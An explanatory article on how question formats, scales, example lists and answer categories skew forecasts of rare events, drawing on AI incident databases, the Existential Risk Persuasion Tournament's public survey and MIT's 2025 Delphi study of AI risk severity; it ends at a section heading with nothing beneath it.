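# How question formats distort forecasts of rare AI incidents and other small counts

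## Forecasts of counts and the ways of asking for them

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often need a forecast of a small number, such as how many disasters AI will have caused by the end of 2030. The answer will probably be low, but nobody knows it today, so a careful forecaster gives a probability to each possible number (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on), with the probabilities adding up to 100%. That set of probabilities is a count forecast. Few people have one ready, so a researcher has to elicit it with a particular wording, scale, order of questions and choice of answers. These make up the elicitation format, and the numbers people give depend partly on it. This matters most for events that have never happened, because there is no record to correct a skewed answer against.

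### The probability of zero

The probability of zero is the probability that a count forecast gives to no events, and one minus it is the chance of at least one event. Two forecasters may both answer "none" when asked for their best guess at the number of AI disasters, although one gives zero a 99% probability and the other 55%. The first sees a 1% chance of a disaster and the second a 45% chance, a difference that matters to an insurer or an emergency planner.

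The usual way to get from an average to a whole set of probabilities is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each count when events arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If λ (lambda) stands for the expected number of events in the period, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). For k = 0 only the first factor remains, so the probability of zero is simply e^(−λ).

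Suppose a forecaster expects 0.2 disasters by the end of 2030, a pace of roughly one every twenty years. If disasters arrive independently, the probability of none is e^(−0.2), or 81.9%. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives 16.4% for exactly one, and the probability of two or more is 1.8%. Under the same assumption, the formula also converts a probability into an expected count. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of at least one disaster gives a 90% chance of none, and so expects −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, disasters.

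The formula assumes that one disaster makes the next neither more nor less likely, so it fails when disasters cluster. If disasters came only in batches of four, say because many companies ran copies of one flawed model, an average of 0.05 batches would still mean 0.2 expected disasters, but the probability of zero disasters would rise to 95.1%.

Uncertainty about the rate also spreads the forecast out. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 90% chance that the expected number is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 1.1, which again gives an average of 0.2.

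| Disasters by the end of 2030 | Steady rate, 0.2 expected | Unsure whether 0.1 or 1.1 expected | Batches of four, 0.2 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 84.8% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 2 or more | 1.8% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

A researcher who collected only the average could not tell these three forecasters apart. The Poisson distribution has one parameter, so the best estimate also fixes the uncertainty around it. O'Leary, Low-Choy and colleagues (2015), in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, gave this as a reason to look for another distribution when they analysed taxonomists' estimates of how many species live on coral reefs. Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, treats counts with extra spread or extra zeros as cases that need an extended model.

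Disasters are only one kind of small count. There are already a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and people disagree about which companies qualify. The number of states that have signed a treaty is always public and cannot exceed the number of states in the world.

### What the incident databases count

A count of AI harms can be zero or in the hundreds, depending on how severe an event must be to be counted. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) divides actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters. An incident is any event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A disaster, as quoted by the British trade association techUK, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and "may test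 or exceed its capacity to cope".

Counts at the lowest tier are large. The AI Incident Database is a public archive, open since 2020, with human editors who review submissions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the database's total at 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather news in many languages and language models to select what qualifies. Its count for January 2026 alone was 435, more than the database's total for all of 2025.

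The running total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger still, at about 19,533 entries when the newest was dated 1 December 2026 and about 19,565 when the newest was dated a day later. These totals include hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. The hazards dated 1 December include a warning from the Danish central bank about cyberattacks and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The distinction between incidents and hazards is also inconsistent. One entry, classed as an incident, combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with a real breach of Canadian government systems. A second entry on the same day appears to cover the Canadian breach again.

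Nobody seems to have published a count of AI disasters in the OECD's sense. On a strict reading the count is zero, but a looser reading might include one or two events. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Google's Android earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. It has another on a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which a targeting system said to use AI reportedly played a part. The earthquake overwhelmed the towns it struck, but careful judges could disagree about whether the failed alerts make it an AI disaster, because the OECD's definition of an incident includes harm that AI leads to indirectly. A forecast of 81.9% for zero disasters by 2030 is therefore partly a forecast of how judges will classify such events.

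Severity ratings might help if they were accurate enough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker in which a language model classifies 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Simon Mylius, who built the tool, reports in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that when he spot-checked an early version, its ratings for about 20% of incidents were one or two points away from a human's. The initiative now rates the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two human experts. That is respectable, and a few errors hardly matter for a count in the hundreds, but they do matter for a count near zero. If the model wrongly rated one entry in 400 as a disaster, a true count of zero among 1,600 entries would come out as four.

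Late reporting also changes the counts. The editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists them with the dates of the events. The oldest event dates from 2020, and at least 37 are from 2025, which adds about 10% to the figure of 362 that Stanford HAI published in April. Many of the new entries come from Kosovo because Atherton, one of the editors, followed up reports of faked election videos and then worked backward through the local press. A forecaster could mistake the results of that search for a surge of harm in Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) gives the yearly totals with a warning that those for past years keep changing.

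In the OECD's monitor, by contrast, late articles tend to add incidents. The software attaches articles to an event for four days, and any later article is likely to show up as a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

Many harms never reach either list. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that journalists cover only some of them. Reporting rules in the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious harms to the authorities. People are unlikely to miss a disaster, but they might miss AI's part in it. The earthquake alerts entered the database more than three years after the earthquake. So a usable question about 2030 has to specify who judges severity, by which definition, and on what date the count is read.

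### Six ways of asking

Each of the formats below should elicit the same belief from a forecaster who holds the Poisson forecast with 0.2 expected disasters.

| Format | Example | This forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability | What is the chance of at least one AI disaster by the end of 2030? | 18.1% |
| Quantiles | What number will the count stay at or below with 75% probability? With 95%? | 0; 1 |
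| Bins | Share 100% among 0, 1, 2 to 5, and more than 5. | 81.9%; 16.4%; 1.8%; almost nothing |
| Slider-drawn curve | Drag the centre and the width of a curve over a scale from 0 to 10. | A peak pressed against the left-hand edge |
| Nested thresholds | What is the chance of at least 1? At least 2? At least 3? | 18.1%; 1.8%; 0.1% |
| Two-step question | What is the chance of at least one? If there is at least one, what is the chance of exactly one? | 18.1%; 90.3% |

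Asking for a probability directly is a fixed-value question, in which the researcher names a value and the forecaster gives the probability. In a quantile question, the researcher names the probability and the forecaster gives the value. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reviews both, using the example of a drug that may cause blood clots. An expert might give the probability that no more than 30% of patients get clots, or the percentage that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below. From a few such answers, an analyst can approximate the whole probability distribution.

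Nested thresholds are a series of fixed-value questions, such as the chance of at least 1 and then the chance of at least 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the chance of exactly 1, and answers that rise with the threshold are an obvious mistake. In the two-step question, the analyst multiplies the chance of any disaster by the chance that there is only one if any occur, and 0.1813 × 0.9033 gives the same 16.4% for exactly one disaster. This format separates uncertainty about whether anything will happen from uncertainty about how much, and for rare events the two can be quite distinct.

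With rare counts, quantile answers can hide differences between forecasts. The forecaster with 81.9% on zero answers 0 at the 75% mark, and so does one with 99%. Some software cannot take such answers. O'Leary and colleagues describe MATCH, a web tool for drawing distributions from experts, whose makers assumed that a person's median would never equal the lowest possible value. But anyone who puts more than half their probability on zero AI disasters has a median of 0, which is also the minimum.

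Asking forecasters to divide probability among bins (answer categories) can also be too coarse for small probabilities. In the "roulette" version that MATCH offers, the expert places chips in bins, and with 20 chips, each is worth 5%. The forecaster above would put 16 chips on zero and three on one, but the last chip would distort the forecast in either direction. Putting it on "2 to 5" would turn 1.8% into 5%, nearly three times too much, while putting it on zero would leave no chance of two or more disasters. People also tend to change their probabilities depending on how many bins there are and how they are divided, which is called partition dependence.

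A curve drawn with sliders is quick to make, easy to read, and well suited to prices or temperatures. For a count, however, it spreads probability over impossible values such as 0.4 disasters.

The order of the questions is also part of the format. O'Leary and colleagues asked their taxonomists first for the absolute limits, then for a realistic range and how sure they were of it, and last for the single most likely number. Asking for the best guess last should keep it from becoming an anchor, an earlier number that pulls later estimates toward it.

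### Why people build the answer as they go

The biases that Falconer and colleagues collect suggest that forecasters work out a distribution when asked, rather than report one they already have, so the six formats could produce different answers even without arithmetic errors. An expert who has recently seen a patient with clots rates clots as more likely. An expert who hears a figure starts from it and adjusts. Experts spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given, and in some studies as few as 65% of their 95% intervals contained the true value. People seem to recall a case, start from some number, and then divide up the remaining probability. Different questions prompt different memories. Asking for the chance of at least one AI disaster may bring to mind the latest cyberattack, while asking "how many?" invites a person to picture a series. Falconer and colleagues think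 that changing the type of question can reduce such biases, but that the way of asking may still affect the result.

What people know limits the forecasts they will give. Someone who knows how rarely airliners crash will not predict fifty crashes next month under any format. The format can shift answers within those limits. For events with no track record, the limits are wide and later data are unlikely to correct the forecast. Falconer and colleagues describe a company that wants to know whether its new security system will fail. It has no data because nobody has broken in yet. A break-in would supply only one observation and would also lead the company to change the system, so the experts' forecast would describe a system no longer in use. Until then, the company has only the experts' answers to whatever questions it happened to ask.

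## Percentages or odds: a public survey on human extinction

Human extinction can happen at most once, so a count forecast for it has only two possible values, zero and one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people for the chance of extinction by 2100 in two formats. Their median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after reading examples of rare events. The probability of no extinction rose only from 95% to 99.99999%, but the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000.

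### The tournament and its public survey

The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who co-wrote one of the tournament's reports, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. They first forecast in private, then argued in teams, and could win cash prizes for useful explanations. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement. The tournament's questions defined extinction as a fall in world population to 5,000 or fewer.

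For comparison, the institute recruited 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These were the median answers:

| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, in odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

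Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the survey in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. The public's percentages fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger first wondered whether asking the other two groups had taught the institute anything.

The institute then surveyed the same members of the public again. This time they first read a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. At least half of them rated human extinction by 2100 as less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

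In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government could justify almost any precaution with the larger figure and hardly any with the smaller.

### The scale and the examples

The institute had changed two things at once, asking respondents for odds and having them first read about lightning and presidents. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought it was the odds, because people see odds in lotteries, where the chances are one in millions, and percentages in elections, where they mostly run from 5% to 95%. To this reader, "0.1%" felt low and "1 in 1,000" felt high, so a person who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" would write very different numbers on the two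 scales.

Another reader expected the rare examples to have the larger effect and proposed two more versions of the question. One would keep percentages but restate the rare examples, with lightning as 0.0003%. The other would use odds with common examples, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Together with the two versions the institute ran, these make a two-by-two experiment:

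| | Percentages | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, or common ones | 5% | no data |
| Rare examples | no data | 1 in 15 million |

To fill the table properly, a researcher would randomly assign people to the four cells, have each person answer once, and compare the medians as ratios. Suppose that odds alone lowered the median 50-fold, to 1 in 1,000, and that rare examples alone lowered it 5,000-fold, to 0.001%. If the two effects simply multiplied, both changes together would lower it 250,000-fold, to 1 in 5 million. The actual median was a third of that, so the researcher would conclude that the examples had the larger effect and that the two changes slightly reinforced each other.

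The experiment would also need a group that answers the percentage question twice, because the institute's respondents gave their odds on a second visit. When asked again, this time with a list of freak accidents, they could reasonably have suspected that the researchers found their first answer too high.

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but the institute tried a variation. According to Karger, it removed the rarest examples from the list and found that several people gave the lowest number still on it. Karger was unsure whether these people were bad at judging small chances or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. Either way, they were ranking the risk below everything on the list, and their number depended on which examples the list included. So the examples clearly matter, but it is still unknown how much the scale itself affects answers.

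### How an earlier number pulls an answer

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The number seemed random to them, yet the median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

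Psychologists have offered three main explanations for effects like this. One is that people adjust too little from their starting point, because they stop at the first value they can believe. This explanation fits extinction well, because few people have a firm idea of the right number. If everything from 5% down to one in a billion seems believable, someone who starts near 50% will stop around 5%, while someone who starts from the chance of a newborn becoming president may not move at all.

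Selective recall is another explanation. When people compare a risk with a number, they think of whatever would make that number right. A list that includes lightning reminds them of freak accidents, and extinction then seems like another freak accident. A percentage scale may instead remind them of pandemics, wars and other things that people discuss in percentages.

People may also read the scale as a hint, assuming the researcher had a reason for choosing those numbers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave such a hint openly. They showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which of the two killed more Americans and how many times more. The instructions included a scale marked in powers of ten from 1 to 1,000,000, to give "an idea of the kinds of numbers you might want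 to use". On average, the students answered that motor vehicle accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. The scale may have encouraged such answers, but it cannot explain why the same students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which was 20 times deadlier. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed errors of that kind to memory, since tornadoes make the news.

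Numbers from a random wheel can anchor people's estimates even though they carry no hint about the answer, so hints cannot explain all anchoring. But in the extinction survey, the researchers chose the examples on purpose, and the people who picked the lowest number available seem to have treated the list as the range of acceptable answers. One could test this by telling some respondents that a computer had picked the examples at random. If their answers still followed the list, taking the list as a hint would not be the main cause.

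The effect also differs from person to person. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, studied a related effect, in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each path that leads to it. A few people with extremely low answers accounted for much of that effect. The extinction result cannot have come from a few people, because the institute reported medians, and a median of 1 in 15 million means at least half the sample answered that low or lower.

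Examples can also inform people. Only 37% of Lichtenstein's students knew that lightning killed more Americans than botulism, although it killed 52 times as many. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. Karger cautioned that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average. For extinction there is no right answer to check against, so researchers can't tell whether an example informed a respondent or merely anchored them.

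### Whole percents and fifty-fifty

People tend to round percentages to whole numbers. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million could write 0.0001%, but few people write such numbers without prompting. If they round to 0%, their answer implies that extinction is impossible, and if they round to 1%, it is 10,000 times higher than they believe. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that in its earlier work the most common answer among Americans to a question about extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Many who answered 1% may have meant only "hardly any chance".

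Forecasters in the tournament rounded too. On four of its extinction questions, between five and ten of the roughly 160 respondents gave a probability of exactly zero, and at least two thirds of those who did were superforecasters.

Some people consider even 15% a small chance. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) warns against taking such figures at face value. It criticizes a widely shared YouGov poll in which Americans supposedly estimated that one in five people in the population is transgender, a belief the post says nobody holds.

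An answer of 50% is even harder to interpret, because some people write it when they mean "I don't know". In laboratory work on one method of paying people for accurate beliefs, people with low scores on cognitive tests were more likely to answer exactly 50%, and a method that asked for frequencies instead produced fewer such answers. A few of them can greatly raise the mean. If ninety people put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and ten write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 5.09%, nearly all of it from those ten. The median stays at 0.1%, which is a good reason to report medians for rare events.

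One remedy is a finer answer scale, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list among the ways to improve forecasts of geopolitical events. A questionnaire can also print small values, so that respondents don't have to think of answers like 0.001% themselves. One survey about existential catastrophe from AI did this with a menu of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. A researcher whose own survey asked for a probability without a menu objected that fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. The researcher argued that so many low options give respondents the impression that low answers are normal. The low values also came first, and the researcher had to scroll down three pages to see 65%, but doubted that the order made much difference.

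The objection is fair, and it is hard to see how any menu could avoid it. A symmetrical menu would need 99.9999% at the top, which would make near-certain extinction look like an ordinary opinion. A menu that started at 1% would force everyone with a lower estimate to round up. Even the actual menu stopped at 1 in a million, well above the median of 1 in 15 million among answers given in odds. An empty answer box gives no hint about which answers are normal, but the 912 graduates' percentages show that people already have their own idea of a normal percentage.

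### Reading odds and stating them

In the institute's survey, estimates were far lower with odds than with percentages, yet odds have a reputation in psychology for making risks look larger. The 1-in-X effect is the reported tendency to judge "1 in 12" as more likely than "3 in 36", although the two are equal. In *“1-in-X” bias*, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) tested this on 975 Americans and others recruited online, in five experiments about catching a disease abroad. Some read that the risk of malaria on a trip to Kenya was 1 in 13, and others that it was 7 in 91. They then rated the risk in words or on a numerical scale, and said how likely they were to cancel the trip.

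The effect was clear when people answered in words and weaker when they answered in numbers. Only one of the four numerical experiments reached statistical significance alone, but together they still showed the effect. On average, people overestimated the risks by 6.0 percentage points when they read them as "1 in X" and by 3.5 points when they read the equivalent ratio. They were also slightly more likely to cancel after reading "1 in X".

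Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, found the same effect with real money in four online studies with 1,039 people. Each participant received £1 and could either give up 5 pence for certain or risk the whole pound in a lottery. Fewer people took the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The effect persisted when the certain loss was 6 pence, which made the lottery the better deal, but disappeared at 7 pence. It has no settled explanation, though one suggestion is that a single case is easy to imagine. When people compare two ratios side by side, the bias can reverse, and they prefer to draw from a tray with 30 red jelly beans in 100 over one with 3 in 10.

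The same distortion could produce both the 1-in-X effect and the survey result, although the two look contradictory. People who read a risk turn a number into a feeling, and survey respondents do the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that "1 in 1,000" feels as likely as "1%". A reader who is told 1 in 1,000 will take it for 1%, which is ten times too high. A respondent who would have written 1% will write 1 in 1,000 on an odds form, which is ten times lower. A hospital that wants patients not to overestimate a side effect might therefore avoid "1 in X", but a survey designer can learn little from this about which scale produces more accurate forecasts.

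The effect is far too small to explain the 750,000-fold gap between the extinction estimates, though. The four risks that Sirota and colleagues used ranged from 1.2% to 33.3% and averaged 14.1%, so their readers' estimates averaged about 20.1% for "1 in X" and 17.6% for the equivalent ratios, making the first about one seventh higher. The distortion may grow for much rarer events, but the rare examples and the freedom to add zeros to X are likelier causes of most of the gap.

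### Whether experts would move as far

If the public's 5% depends on the question format, the experts' 6% may too. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, said that the size of the effect had surprised the whole team but that it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed careful views on these risks, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than educated members of the public.

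The reader who had raised the problem agreed but pointed out that nobody knew how much less. Suppose that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' numbers 1,000-fold and the experts' 10,000-fold. Both groups would be far steadier than the public, as the employee predicted. But the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The tournament's best-known finding, that experts worry much more about AI than superforecasters do, would disappear.

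Some evidence supports the employee. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were able to use very small numbers on a percentage scale. But Sirota and colleagues found that more numerate people, though more accurate overall, were no less sensitive to the 1-in-X effect, so skill with numbers may not protect people from every effect of format.

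The tournament also gave the experts background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. One participant suspected that people treated the 10% estimates in the material as the pessimists' position and did not want to go above them. The superforecasters had the same list and still gave far lower estimates, so the list did not determine anyone's answer, but it may have made 3% seem moderate. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting against critics who put more weight on systemic risk, concedes that it is unclear how much its methods improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

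Only repeating the odds question with experts and superforecasters would settle the matter. Karger said that as of 2024 the institute had not done this, though it had begun to work on the general problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) set out plans to test whether top forecasters can reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, and to try questions that ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, being struck by lightning. By 2024 Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. It used risks whose chances are roughly known, such as dying from lightning or a falling fridge, so that researchers could see which question format produced the most accurate answers. Karger said that after a few hundred participants some formats were doing better than others, though that might not hold up. The results do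 not seem to have appeared since.

A reader of Morris's post suggested a format that doesn't need the lightning comparison. Respondents would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. But the researcher would still have to decide how many steps to show, and someone who wants to say "almost no chance" might again pick the last step.

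## Sharing 100 points among five levels of harm: the 2025 Delphi study

In late 2025, a team led from MIT asked 272 experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030. For each risk, an expert shared 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, the experts gave catastrophe 10 points or more for 18 of the 24 risks. An expert with no opinion who split the points evenly would have given it 20. In the extinction survey, a list of example probabilities changed people's answers a lot. The Delphi experts saw no such list, but the five levels may have influenced their answers too, because people tend to put something in every category they are shown.

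### The question and the answers

A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds. They answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

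MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has put the question on its website. Experts said how likely each level of harm from a risk was over five years if governments and companies carried on as before. They also answered for a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The team defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
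|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The risk with the highest average severity was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. Its mean chance of catastrophe was 21.5%. False information ranked fifth, at 12.8%. The new measures lowered the averages, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

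On MIT's summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team argues that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable and require countermeasures. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues are more cautious, using 10% only as a reference level and warning that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. Changing the number of harm levels could also move a risk across that threshold.

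### Equal shares as a starting point

Someone who knows nothing about the ten candidates in a competition will probably give each a 10% chance of winning. Psychologists call this equal share the ignorance prior. It depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, which a researcher can influence through the wording of a question. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, which suggests a chance of 1 in 2. Asked the equivalent question of whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which suggests a chance of 1 in 7.

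Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated this in 2003, in experiments with small groups. For *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman published their plan in advance, then repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans. They also calculated effect sizes for the originals. An effect size of 0.5 means that the two groups' averages were roughly half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

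| What people judged in 2003 | "Will it happen?" wording | "Which one will happen?" wording | Effect size | Replication in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events they knew almost nothing about, such as the hottest day | 19% gave exactly the equal share for the listed outcomes | 49% did | 0.55 | Supported for two of three questions, more weakly |
| A group of outcomes that made up more than half of the possibilities | Mean answer 61% | Mean answer 72% | 0.87 | Supported, more weakly |
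| A job candidate's chances, after reading part of a recommendation letter | Median answer 40% | Median answer 23% | 0.47 | Supported, more weakly |
| Which of two options to choose, with real rewards for some | 23% took the riskier one | 11% took it | 0.32 (for a difference in proportions) | No consistent support |

The original samples were too small to give very precise estimates. The last experiment had 144 participants, and Ding and Feldman calculate that a proper test would have needed 508. They call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as mixed. Both descriptions are fair, because the wording still changed the probabilities people stated, though by less than in 2003, but did not reliably change their choices.

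None of these participants had to share out points. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a method much closer to the Delphi study's, in which an analyst lists a set of events and a person gives a probability for each. All five of their studies showed partition dependence, with answers leaning towards an even split over the listed events. Fox and Clemen suspect that people anchor on equal shares and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field designs such questions, showed it. Smithson and Segale (2009), in *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities*, found that asking for a range instead of a single number did not remove the bias.

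It is hard to guess from this how strongly the Delphi panel leaned towards an even split. The experts rated only their own subjects, which should have made the bias smaller. But knowing how a model might help to design a weapon is different from knowing how often such help leads to a million deaths, which nobody has a record of. The panel's knowledge may have been weakest at the catastrophic end of the scale.

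### Taking the even split back out

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a stated probability as a weighted average of what a person believes and the equal share. With five levels, the equal share is one fifth, so

report = w/5 + (1 − w) × belief

where w is the weight on the even split, between 0 and 1. If w is 0.25, an expert who gives catastrophe a 4% chance will report 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4%, or 8%. Solving for the belief gives

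belief = (report − w/5) / (1 − w)

Nobody has measured w for this panel, but the answers limit how large it can be. Even experts who thought a catastrophe impossible would report a probability of w/5, so no average can fall below that. The lowest averages in the study were about 5%, so if one w applies to every risk, it cannot be much above 0.25. The table shows the beliefs implied by this upper limit.

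| Risk | Reported, no new measures | Belief if w = 0.25 | Reported, with measures | Belief if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.0% | 12% | 9.3% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 21.3% | 12% | 9.3% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 17.3% | 11% | 8.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 15.5% | 7% | 2.7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 10.4% | 5% to 10% | 0% to 6.7% |

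The correction lowers false information by more than two points and slightly raises dangerous capabilities, because the even split pulls answers towards 20% from both sides. The even split could therefore explain part of the pattern, in particular why the less alarming risks scored as high as they did, but not the highest figures. This holds for any w, since with five levels a report above 20% always implies a belief above 20%. However, the average for dangerous capabilities is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

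The correction matters more near the 10% line. A belief of 10% would produce a report of 12.5%, so any risk with a reported average between 10% and 12.5% would drop below the line, and false information would barely stay above it. The even split would also hide some of the benefit that experts expect from new measures. For competitive dynamics, the reported chance of catastrophe falls by 58% with the measures, but the implied belief falls by 83%.

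The formula describes averages better than individuals. One expert gave 70 points to substantial harm from discrimination, 30 to severe harm and none to the other levels. The formula gives a zero only if w is zero, so this expert felt no pull, though others may have felt a strong one.

Some experts may have been considering fewer than five levels. One wrote that AI in disinformation campaigns had already caused deaths, and so gave negligible and minor harm only 0.1% each. Someone who rules out the two lowest levels has three left, so an equal split gives each 33%. If everyone had reasoned this way, the lowest averages would limit w to about 0.15, and the highest reported figure, 21.5%, would imply a belief of 19.4%. The form could then have inflated even that figure, but only by about two points.

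The experts' average level of harm is also ambiguous evidence of a bias toward even splits. If the levels are scored from 1 to 5, an even split averages exactly 3, or "substantial", and Saeri and colleagues note that typical scores clustered there. But AI has already caused harm on that scale, so an unbiased expert might well have given the same average.

### A rerun with three levels or ten

Since every expert saw the same five levels, the answers cannot separate belief from the pull of the form. A rerun could do it by randomly giving experts forms with more or fewer levels below catastrophe, while keeping the definition of catastrophe the same. If w is 0.25, the formula predicts these averages:

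| Levels on the form | Equal share | False information | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20.3% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.1% | 24.8% |
| 5 (the actual form) | 20% | 12.8% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 19.0% |

If the averages stayed the same on every form, w would be zero and the published figures would need no such correction. The formula predicts a difference of only 3.3 points between three levels and five, too small to show up clearly in a single risk whose interval is almost ten points wide. But the predicted shift is the same for all 24 risks, so pooling them would help. Comparing two levels with ten would be easier still, because the predicted gap is 10 points.

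The reported chance of catastrophe also depends on which end of the scale gets the extra levels. Suppose the team split catastrophe in two, at 100 million deaths. Catastrophe would then have two of the six boxes, so an equal split of the points would give it 33%, and its reported chance for false information would rise to 16.1%. If the team instead split negligible harm in two, the reported chance would fall to 12.0%.

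### Averages, volunteers and earlier answers

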